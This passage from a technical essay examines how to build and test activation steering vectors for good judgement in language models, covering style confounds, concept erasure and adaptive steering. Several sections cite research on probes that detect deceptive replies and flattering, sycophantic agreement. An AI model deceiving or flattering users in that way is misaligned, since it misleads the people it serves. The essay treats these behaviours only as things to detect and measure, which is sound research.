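In step 5, "chance" is a range of AUROC values. With 960 independent answers, a classifier that had learned nothing would usually have an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.54. Answers to the same case resemble one another, so the real range is a bit wider.

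If every cell is full, step 6 gives the same vector as pooling all the answers. The two methods differ when some answers are unusable. Suppose there are two registers and the researcher throws out 30% of the blunt sound answers. In a pooled average, 59% of the sound answers are now reflective, compared with 50% of the unsound ones. With the lengths used earlier (4 for style, 1 for quality), this imbalance adds 0.35 units of style to the vector. The reflective advice to invest then scores 1.4, while the blunt advice to keep the savings scores 1.0. Subtracting within each register avoids the problem.

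Holding out whole registers is a stricter test than holding out random answers, because a direction can't pass just by capturing quirks of the styles used to build it. Venkatesh and Kurapath similarly tested their vectors on prompts with new topics and genres.

### The savings example

In the first version of Maria's case, the $9,000 is all she has. In the second, she has another $200,000, and a bank guarantees that she will get back at least $15,000 from the restaurant after five years. Two bare recommendations make sense in either version:

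- "Keep the $9,000 in the bank. Being able to get at it matters more than what the restaurant could earn."
- "Put the $9,000 in the restaurant. What it could earn matters more than being able to get at the money."

Each has 20 words, and most of the words are the same.

| | Only the $9,000 | $200,000 more and a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it in the bank | Sound | Unsound |
| Put it in the restaurant | Unsound | Sound |

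With the first version alone, the sound advice would always be to keep the money, and the direction might represent only caution, or the word "keep". With both versions, each text counts as sound once and unsound once, so the effects of its wording cancel, as do the effects of the two sets of facts. This leaves only what the model computes by combining the advice with the facts. If it computes nothing from the combination, the vector is noise and will fail on new cases.

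In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) used equally tight pairs for deception. The model's reply in both halves of a pair is the same unfinished true sentence, and only the system prompt differs, calling the model honest or deceptive. On a new dataset where the honest and deceptive replies were again identical, four of their five probes had an AUROC above 0.95. On another, where the replies differed, the best probe reached only 0.706. A wisdom direction built from identical answers could also perform worse when the answers differ.

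Pairs can be matched even more closely. For emotion, *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses sentences like "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", which differ in one word. But a four-word sentence can't show a trait that depends on the facts of a case.

Real advice usually mentions those facts, so the same full answers can't be used in both versions. For example, "That's your emergency money" is false once Maria has another $200,000. Each version therefore needs its own texts. Their wording no longer cancels exactly, so step 5 has to detect any imbalance. The four answers to Maria given earlier fill the reflective and blunt cells of the first version.

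If we write an activation as (style, quality) and ignore everything else, the reflective answers have activations (4, 1) and (4, 0), and the blunt ones have (0, 1) and (0, 0). Subtracting the lower-quality answer from the higher-quality one gives (0, 1) in each register, so the average difference is also (0, 1). The ordinary collection described earlier gave (3.2, 0.5).

The reflective advice to invest is a hybrid, like the images in a well-known dataset from vision research. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes these images as having the outline of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin.

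### Reversing the contrast

The same 960 answers also yield a register vector, r. The researcher keeps the decision fixed and subtracts one register from another, for instance the blunt advice to keep the savings from the reflective advice to keep them. In the small example, r = (4, 0). Four registers give three such vectors, one for each register compared with blunt.

*From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) uses a contrast of this kind to imitate a user's writing. It compares activations on the user's answers with activations on the model's answers to the same requests, so the shared content cancels out. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) uses both contrasts at once for image generation. It compares one prompt with a second that has the same style but different content, and with a third that has the same content but a different style.

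A high cosine between the style direction r and a wisdom vector suggests that the wisdom vector captures style. The vector from the ordinary collection has a cosine of 0.99 with r. A cosine near 0 doesn't rule out the same problem, because a model may have several unrelated directions that produce the same style.

Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*. They had a small Qwen model write abstracts for scientific papers from an outline, in the style of a given author. They computed one set of steering vectors by taking the average activation on three of the author's abstracts and subtracting the average on abstracts the model had written for the same papers in its default style. They generated the other set with a network they had trained to predict a useful vector from the three abstracts.

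Each author's two vectors had an average cosine similarity of about −0.04, as expected for unrelated vectors. But a classifier attributed 34.5% of the 203 abstracts to the right author with the first set of vectors and 35.0% with the second, a difference of one abstract.

The finding that two unrelated directions work equally well is weaker than it sounds. The classifier was already right for 31.0% of the abstracts without steering, because authors tend to write about the same topics, and each kind of vector added only about 4 points. Popp and colleagues also acknowledge that the learned vectors may have made the text more like human writing in general, rather than like one author's. Still, if the result holds up, removing r from a wisdom vector could leave a second style direction in place. Researchers therefore have to judge the vectors by what the steered model chooses.

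### Which texts to subtract

Popp and colleagues also compared two kinds of negative text. Subtracting the model's own default abstracts for the same papers gave 36.0% accuracy on their validation set, while subtracting the average of the other styles gave 34.0%. At slightly later layers, the figures were 35.0% and 31.0%. The differences are four and eight abstracts, so they are suggestive at best.

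They conclude that the negative texts should show what the output has to move away from. For wisdom, that would be the model's own bad advice. A researcher could collect cases in which the unsteered model recommends the worse option, use those answers as the negatives, and create the positives by editing each answer to recommend the better option in the same style. The vector would then start from mistakes the model makes, which may be very different from the foolish answers a writer would invent.

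*AutoLexSteer* automates the construction of contrasting text, using a format borrowed from word-guessing games. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", GPT-4o writes a list of clues for each word. Both lists contain "money" and "finance", but the list for "bank" adds clues like "teller" and the list for "treasury" adds clues like "bonds". The shared clues keep the topic the same, and the other clues should supply the difference between the two words.

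Four filters then remove about three quarters of the pairs. The first removes pairs whose clues give the word away or whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens. In the second, GPT-4o checks the remaining pairs for balance. The third uses a probe to check that the steered model represents the two lists differently, and the fourth removes near-duplicates.

The same method can steer behaviour. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how strongly it showed the intended behaviour. The score should stay low on unrelated prompts.

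| | Refusal, harmful requests | Refusal, unrelated prompts | Honesty, leading claims | Honesty, unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 1.36 | 0.58 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Clue lists | 1.66 | 0.28 | 1.54 | 0.30 |

The vectors from clue lists had more effect where it was wanted and less elsewhere. *AutoLexSteer* calls the behavioural results preliminary. People still had to choose the words to steer away from. For honesty, these were "sycophantic", "hedge" and "sidestep", so the vector was meant to reduce hedging, which a vector for wisdom might be built to increase.

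The filters would be useful for wisdom, but the clue lists probably wouldn't. Clues for "wise" would be words like "sage", "elder" and "proverb", so a vector made from them would represent what people associate with the word. The probe filter also has the drawback of favoring pairs with leftover style differences, because it keeps pairs that the model can distinguish and those are the easiest.

### Removing style from a finished vector

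If a researcher already has a wisdom vector v from ordinary texts, the simplest repair is to subtract the part of it that lies along r:

v′ = v − ((v·r)/(r·r)) r

In the invented example, v = (3.2, 0.5) and r = (4, 0), so v·r = 12.8 and r·r = 16. We subtract (12.8/16)r = 0.8r from v and get v′ = (0, 0.5), which has only a quality component.

This works well because r matches the style in v exactly and is perpendicular to quality. Suppose instead that r comes from slightly different registers and has a cosine of 0.9 with the style in v. Subtraction then leaves 1.4 units of style and 0.5 units of quality, and the cosine with quality rises only from 0.15 to 0.34. So v can still be mostly style after subtracting a register vector that seems close to the right one.

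If style and quality overlap, subtracting the style direction removes some quality too. When two directions have a cosine of ρ, removing one leaves the other with 1 − ρ² of its squared length (*Hidden not Deleted*, 2026). At ρ = 0.3, 91% remains, but at ρ = 0.8, only 36% does.

The result depends on which texts are used to compute r. In the ordinary collection, reflective answers also give sound advice more often, so subtracting the blunt average from the reflective average gives r = (4, 0.4) instead of (4, 0). Removing this r from v still leaves almost pure quality, but only 0.18 units instead of 0.5, so noise can hide it more easily. In the extreme collection, where every wise text is reflective and every unwise one is blunt, r equals v, so removing r from v leaves nothing.

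### Erasing register from the activations

Concept erasure edits activations so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen property from them. *LEACE* (2023) solves the linear version of this problem exactly. It proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. Erasing register therefore requires making the average activation the same for reflective and blunt text.

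Many edits achieve this. LEACE finds the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − m)

Here m is the overall average. W rescales the activations so they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part that correlates with register, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Projecting out r directly, as in the last section, also equalises the averages, but usually changes the activations more than necessary because it ignores how their entries vary together.

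In one test, the researchers erased gender from a language model's representations of short biographies. A classifier's accuracy at predicting people's professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between how often it correctly identified men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158.

A likely reason is that LEACE equalises the averages over all the biographies, while the gap compares men and women within each profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes these two requirements. For wisdom, reflective answers might score 1 point higher than blunt ones when the recommendation is sound and 1 point lower when it is unsound. The overall difference would be 0, but style would still affect the scores within both groups. A researcher should therefore check for leftover style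 separately in sound and unsound answers.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also points out that equal averages don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. If four reflective answers score 1, 1, 1 and −3 and four blunt ones all score 0, both averages are 0, but a reflective answer outscores a blunt one 75% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.75.

Erasure can also damage other abilities. *LEACE* reports an experiment that erased grammatical categories, such as noun and verb, at every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older, cruder method of erasing the same information. Erasing random directions did not change the error. So if a model gave worse advice after someone erased style, the erasure method could have caused part of the decline.

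In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters tried to limit such damage with SPLICE, which erases one property while keeping the activations' covariance with a second one unchanged. They used it to remove stereotypes about professions (plumbers are men) while keeping facts about gender (waitresses are women). The table shows how much a one-point increase in each score multiplied the odds that the model would write "he" rather than "she".

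| | Llama 2 7B, stereotype | Llama 2 7B, fact | Llama 3 8B, stereotype | Llama 3 8B, fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed the effect of stereotypes. SPLICE kept more of the factual effect, though it raised that effect in one model and lowered it in the other. Holsteg and colleagues made these edits at the last layer and report that SPLICE sometimes fails in the middle layers, where people usually steer.

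For wisdom, SPLICE would protect soundness. With an ordinary collection, this could also protect style, because the sound answers are more reflective. With the invented frequencies, the protected difference between sound and unsound answers would consist of 1.6 units of style and 1 unit of quality, and a steering vector taken from the edited activations would point in the same direction as that difference. In the crossed design, the protected difference is all quality.

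All these methods remove only what a linear classifier can find. *MANCE* (2026) lists two that go further, IGBP and Obliviator, but Obliviator may change the number of entries in the activations, in which case they couldn't simply go back into the model. MANCE itself can be added to any eraser, and it keeps the edited activations close to naturally occurring ones. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) trains a projection meant to preserve the distances between activations. LEACE's developers suspect that no method can hide a property from every possible classifier without damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

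### Denoising and token masks

In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) clean up the activations before averaging them. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set, many of which people can interpret. The researchers find the features that best separate the positive texts from the negative ones, multiply them by a factor between 10 and 100, and convert the result back into activations. Then they take the difference of means as usual.

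They tested the vectors on 50 prompts per concept in Llama 3.1 8B. The success rate is the share of prompts on which steering added the intended behaviour, minus the share on which steering removed it.

| Concept | Difference of means | After denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18% | 24% |
| Corrigibility | 28% | 30% |
| Preference for immediate rewards | 12% | 18% |
| Amazon reviews | 38% | 44% |
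| Political speech | 20% | 36% |
| Twitter sentiment | −2% | 2% |

All six rates rose, but most gains were only one to three prompts. Zhao and colleagues also tried 35 combinations of settings for each concept, so some of the gain may come from picking one that scored well by chance.

Denoising could make a wisdom direction worse. If hedging separates the two sets of texts better than soundness does, the method will amplify the features for hedging, because it treats whatever separates the sets as signal. It can therefore remove noise but not a confound. It would make more sense to apply it to the crossed answers and amplify only features that separate sound from unsound advice in every register.

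A simpler method is to use a token mask, which limits the average to the tokens where the trait should appear. In the earlier example of a 200-token answer, style contributed 4 units and the recommendation 1. If a mask keeps only the 10 tokens that state the recommendation, and reflective wording affects 5 of them, style still contributes 4 units but the recommendation contributes 20.

Bajwa and Poesio used masks for all three behaviours they studied. For deception, the mask in their example keeps 7 of 56 tokens and leaves out the system prompt because it contains the label. For high-stakes conversations, they removed the formatting tokens that every conversation shares, which made up 53% of the tokens in a training example.

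Their results for sycophancy show why the choice of tokens matters. In each example, a professor states a belief, such as which country Bishkek is in, and the model agrees or disagrees in a fixed sentence in which usually only the last word differs. A difference of means taken at the last token detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.976, and 0.879 on new questions about arithmetic. The two probes that averaged over the whole reply did worst on both sets. For high-stakes conversations, the order was reversed on new data because the evidence is spread over the whole text.

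These figures compare ways of averaging within a mask, so they support masking only indirectly. A mask also can't remove style that attention has copied to the tokens it keeps. And at the recommendation, the activation may mostly reflect which word is there, such as "keep" or "invest". Ending every answer with the same sentence, such as "That's my advice.", and reading the activation at its full stop could avoid this.

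### How matching can fail

Rewriting a text in another register often changes what it says. In the "expert" pair that Cho and colleagues published, both texts answer a question about superconducting qubits. The expert version explains the physical effect the qubits rely on, while the plain version describes them as computer parts that use "cold temperatures and electricity", so a reader learns different things from each. In one of Venkatesh and Kurapath's pairs for formality, the formal prompt asks for a professional email about the quarter's results and the informal one asks for a text to a friend, so the audience and purpose change along with the tone.

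When advice is rewritten in another register, conditions are the part most likely to be lost. For example, "Invest at most $1,000, and only if he shows you his accounts" might become "Go for it, but not with everything" in the blunt register. To prevent this, the writer should have a fixed list of points to include, and readers should summarize the decision and conditions in each answer without seeing the other versions. If the four summaries don't match, someone has to rewrite the version that differs. Some registers need more than 25 words to include every point, and it is better to raise the limit for all four than to let one drop a condition.

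Hidden cues are harder to deal with, because a classifier can only check the features that someone thought of. For example, sound answers might more often put the reason before the recommendation. In the study with the cat-shaped elephants, the researchers separated the network's activations into a part for content and a part for style, but they could still recover style well from both. Bajwa and Poesio anticipated that agreement could be a cue, since a model that flatters a user also agrees with the user. In 29% of their non-sycophantic examples, the user was right and the model honestly agreed. But they didn't test separately whether their probes could distinguish honest agreement from flattery, and they say that their sycophancy scores may partly reflect agreement.

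No check can rule out every cue, but a different person or model should write the held-out register, because one writer's cues are unlikely to appear in another's text. It also helps to look for the cue that would do the most damage and build examples in which it points the wrong way, as Bajwa and Poesio did.

The third objection is that matching may remove part of wisdom along with style. Statisticians call this over-control, which means adjusting for part of the effect one is trying to measure. For example, hedges can express humility, which is part of wisdom. If both sides contain equally many hedges, the direction can't represent the humility they express.

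Much of this humility can be expressed in the decision instead of the wording. "Ask to see his accounts first" and "put in no more than you could lose" are recommendations, and whoever writes the answer key can mark them as better than either extreme. Matching leaves them in the texts because it equalises only the wording.

The design so far does lose well-placed hedging. A good adviser sounds more certain about grinding brakes than about a new restaurant. A second set of pairs can preserve this difference. Both sides of each pair make the same recommendation, but on the good side the adviser hedges when the facts leave real doubt and speaks plainly when they don't, and on the bad side the adviser does the reverse. The two sides contain the same number of hedges overall, so the subtraction removes the general habit of hedging and keeps the match between hedges and doubt, if the model represents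 it.

Reflective wording may itself help the model choose better. To find out, a researcher can steer with the matched vector alone, r alone, and both together, at strengths that disturb the model equally, and compare the choices. If including r leads to sounder recommendations, the researcher should put it back.

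## Whether good judgement can be a single direction

Even if the wise and unwise examples are matched for style, the resulting direction may not capture anything useful. Good judgement may not correspond to a single direction, because the right advice depends on the case.

### One push and two opposite cases

Suppose two people ask a model for advice. One has sudden chest pain and wonders whether to call an ambulance or see how he feels tomorrow. He should call at once. The other has just argued with her manager and is about to send an angry resignation, and she should wait.

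The argument against steering with a wisdom direction has three premises:

1. Ordinary steering adds the same vector αv to the activations, whatever the user asks.
2. Adding the same vector moves the model's decisions the same way on every question, for example towards waiting.
3. Good judgement calls for opposite decisions in different cases.

If all three are true, a fixed vector can shift a general tendency but can't by itself supply the right answer. Pushing the model towards deliberation makes it more likely to tell both the woman and the man to sleep on it, which helps her but could kill him.

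Shifting a tendency can still help. Let u be the model's score for acting minus its score for waiting, so that it recommends acting when u is positive. Suppose u is 3 for the chest pain and 1 for the resignation, so the model recommends acting in both cases. Lowering u by 2 in each case gives 1 and −1, which makes both answers right. Lowering it by 4 gives −1 and −3, so the model recommends waiting even to the man who needs an ambulance.

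This works only because the model already rates the chest pain as more urgent. If the chest pain scored 1 and the resignation 3, any shift that took the resignation below 0 would also take the chest pain below 0. A uniform shift can correct a model that is too hasty or too timid overall, but it never changes the order of the scores.

The third premise would not be refuted if both answers followed the same rule, such as "avoid the mistake you can't undo". Somebody would still have to apply the rule to the facts, and the vector contains no facts about chest pain.

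The argument also applies only to steering. Once an answer exists, a model could use the same direction to represent that it fits the facts, whether the advice is to call an ambulance or to get a night's sleep. The crossed design in the last section tests for such a direction. Finding one wouldn't settle whether steering along it helps, since adding the vector might only make the model more confident in whatever it was going to recommend.

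### How one vector can produce opposite answers

The second premise is the weakest. The later layers receive the sum of the vector and the activation, so the same vector can affect them differently in different contexts. As with the logits earlier, adding a small αv changes u by about α(g·v), where the sensitivities g vary from question to question. The same v could raise u for the chest pain question and lower it for the resignation question. This might happen if the vector switched on a useful process, such as comparing the worst outcomes of the two options.

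In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) showed that a single vector can do something like this for simple tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word. No fixed shift between words can produce opposites. If adding v to "hot" gave "cold" and adding v to "cold" gave "hot", then adding v twice would change nothing, and v would have to be 0. So the rest of the network has to compute the answer.

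To build the vector, the researchers gave models prompts containing worked examples, such as words followed by their opposites. They then scrambled the examples, replaced one attention head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects (ten heads in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model). They added this vector to the model's activations about a third of the way through its layers while it read a new word with no examples.

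Adding the vector raised average accuracy over six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and past tenses, from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures cover only words that the model got right when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector brings out. The vector had much less effect when Todd and colleagues added it in the late layers. They infer that it triggers nonlinear computation that needs the remaining layers to run.

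The extraction method mattered. Adding the average activation of a whole layer instead got GPT-J to only 9.5%. That average wasn't a difference between two sets of texts, so the result isn't direct evidence against the difference of means. But even when a useful vector exists, it may be hard to find by plain averaging.

Judgement is a much harder task than finding opposites. The opposite of "hot" is one familiar word, whereas good advice about a resignation depends on savings, prospects and how bad the job is. The reasoning vectors mentioned earlier, which can raise accuracy, are a somewhat closer parallel. A researcher could still adapt the method used for opposites by writing prompts that list short cases, each followed by "act" or "wait". The decisions would be correct in one set of prompts and shuffled in the other. One-word answers carry little style, so the contrast between the two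 sets would be unlikely to capture it.

A fixed vector at a fixed strength would support the reply only if it improved both kinds of decision. The table shows invented results for three conditions.

| | Right when one should act | Right when one should wait |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 70% | 50% |
| Vector that only adds caution | 50% | 75% |
| Vector that improves judgement | 80% | 70% |

If a vector pushes every case towards waiting, even by different amounts, the first column can't rise. A rise in both columns would therefore show that the vector does more than shift a tendency, provided an unrelated vector of similar strength doesn't produce the same rise.

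Caution should be right in only half of the cases, as with the answer key described earlier. If waiting were right in 80% of them, the cautious vector would score 70% overall, almost as high as the better vector's 72%.

### Why some behaviours are easier to steer than others

In practice, a single steering vector sometimes moves decisions in opposite directions on different questions, though not usually helpfully. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, gave early evidence of this from 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, with most sets covering a particular behaviour or opinion. They steered two chat models at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how quickly the preference for the intended answer changed on each question as the strength increased. In several sets, the preference fell on almost half of the questions.

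For some behaviours, including a preference for immediate rewards, the questions formed two clusters that responded differently to steering. Tan and colleagues suggest that a behaviour may resist steering because the model represents it as several separate behaviours. This seems quite possible for wisdom, since tests of wisdom agree only weakly with each other. A trait could also need several dimensions. Kumar argued this for deception, though not conclusively.

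Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the example texts that predict how well a vector works. They studied 36 of these behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using 250 pairs to extract each vector and 500 questions to test it. Steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of the questions on average, ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

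Two measures predicted both larger effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. The first is agreement, the average cosine between the difference within each pair and the overall steering vector. The second is separation, which compares the positive and negative activations after projecting them onto the vector:

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √((variance⁺ + variance⁻)/2)

Suppose the two sets have averages of 1 and −1. If the variance in each set is 0.25, d′ is 4 and the sets hardly overlap, but if it is 4, d′ is 1 and they overlap a lot.

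Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, also compared the lengths of the differences. For the most steerable behaviours, a typical pair's difference was about twice as long as the average of all the differences. For the least steerable ones, it was more than four times as long, because differences in conflicting directions cancel when averaged. If all the differences had the same length, these ratios would correspond to an agreement of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. So even for behaviours that steer well, the differences are far from perfectly aligned, though some of the misalignment is probably noise that averaging removes.

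Braun concludes that adding one constant vector is too inflexible for behaviours that a single direction doesn't capture. The evidence comes from one older model answering multiple-choice questions, and Braun acknowledges that it is correlational.

A consistent difference in style between wise and unwise texts would produce high values on these measures even if wisdom were not a single direction. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, the wise text is reflective and the unwise one blunt, which adds 4 units along the style direction. Suppose also that the better decision adds 1 unit in a different direction for each pair, and that these directions are at right angles to one another and to style. The agreement would be 0.97, even though the pairs share no direction for judgement. If the researcher matched the pairs for style, the agreement would drop to 0.1.

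The thesis contains some evidence that agreement between pairs can rise without improving steering. In one variation, Braun left out the answer and put an instruction before each question, encouraging the behaviour on the positive side and discouraging it on the negative side. The pairs then agreed much better. For most behaviours, a vector from ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from the full set. Yet none of the seven kinds of prompt he tried steered clearly better than the others. The pairs probably agreed because they all contained the same contrast between instructions, just as badly matched wisdom pairs all contain the same contrast between styles. However, the test questions used the format of the original prompts, which may have put the instruction vectors at a disadvantage.

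The seven kinds of prompt also gave quite different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. Behaviours that steered well with one kind of prompt tended to steer well with the others. If wisdom is hard to steer because of how the model represents it, rewriting the prompts might not help much.

Agreement is more useful after matching. Low agreement then means that either the model has no common direction for good decisions or the data are too noisy to find it, and more cases could help distinguish the two. High agreement is encouraging, but it could still come from a cue that the matching missed.

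### Abstract concepts and surface features

Abstraction alone doesn't seem to make a concept such as wisdom hard to steer. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, compared 150 concepts, 50 at each of three levels of abstraction. The lowest level covers surface format, such as emojis or capital letters. The middle level covers features of discourse, such as sarcasm or hedging, and the highest covers personas, topics and the overall framing of an answer.

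They steered three small models on 50 prompts, producing 1.4 million answers across all settings. A judge model counted an answer as a success if it showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. The table gives the success rates for the difference of means.

| Model | Surface format | Discourse | Persona, topic or framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.3% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12.2% | 29.7% | 27.0% |
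| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.2% | 20.6% | 19.5% |

The rates are low partly because they pool many steering strengths, including ones that were too weak or too strong. Vectors from a trained classifier gave the same order of levels in all three models.

Fan and colleagues suggest that linear vectors capture surface features less well than richer, more abstract ones. Another possible explanation is that many of the surface concepts are exact requirements, such as three bullet points or two sentences. A constant push towards bullet points doesn't make the model stop after the third. Good judgement resembles these concepts in that the right amount of caution also depends on the situation.

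The higher levels contain much of what makes an answer sound wise, such as frequent hedging, softening phrases like "it may help", weighing pros and cons, and the persona of a careful doctor. Giving the right advice isn't one of the 150 concepts, and the judge didn't check for it. The results therefore make it more plausible that a vector could produce a wise manner, but provide little evidence about whether one could produce good judgement.

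Even for these concepts, the strength that worked depended on the concept and, to a lesser degree, the prompt. A strength that makes a model suitably careful when asked about a resignation could be too weak or too strong for another question.

### Vectors that cause behaviour and vectors that stay stable

Even if a researcher found a direction that distinguished good advice from bad in every register, the model might not use that direction to produce its recommendations.

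In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson found such a split for seven relations between words, including opposites and cause and effect. They extracted function vectors from four models using open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the vectors from open questions were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice questions.

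They also looked for attention heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts involved the same relation, whatever the format. They added up the outputs of these heads to get what they call concept vectors. Depending on the model, only zero to four of the top 20 heads for concept vectors were also among the top 20 for function vectors.

To compare the two kinds of vector, they mixed examples of opposites with examples of English-to-French translation in a single prompt, then tried to steer the model towards opposites. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B had a 49% probability of beginning a French translation and only a 2% probability of answering "sweet". The table shows which continuation gained most when they added each vector.

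| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open questions, French | Start of a French word, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The multiple-choice function vector mostly made the model produce the punctuation of a multiple-choice answer. The concept vectors steered the model toward the relation, but they usually had smaller effects than function vectors from the matching format, and they did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that concept vectors can strengthen a task already present in the prompt, while function vectors can start one.

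A style-matched wisdom direction could have the same weakness as a concept vector. The crossed design averages over registers, so it favours whatever stays the same across them, which may not be what drives the model's choices. A direction could pass every detection test without improving the advice. A vector that improves blunt advice might also do nothing for reflective advice, so a researcher should also extract and test a separate vector for each register. This is only an analogy, because relations between single words are far simpler than judgement and a change of format isn't quite a change of register.

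### Letting the push depend on the question

If a fixed vector can't help with both chest pain and resignations, one could give up the first premise and steer the model differently for each question, as several recent methods do. *Learning to Steer* (2025) trains a small network to predict a steering vector from the activation at the end of the user's query, in models that handle images as well as text. *IDEEA* (2026) keeps a set of directions and picks one according to the current activation. *Where to Steer* (2026) instead chooses the layer at which to add the vector.

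A method of this kind could push the model towards acting when someone has chest pain and towards waiting when someone is angry. But in a version like *Learning to Steer*, the training examples would have to show which push suits which question, so whoever wrote them would supply part of the judgement. The small network would supply another part by classifying the question.

Better advice from an adaptive method wouldn't show that good judgement is a single direction. Comparing the method with a fixed vector on the same balanced set of cases would be more informative. If the fixed vector did equally well on both kinds of case, the extra network would be unnecessary. If only the adaptive method improved the advice on both kinds, the model would apparently need different pushes for different cases.
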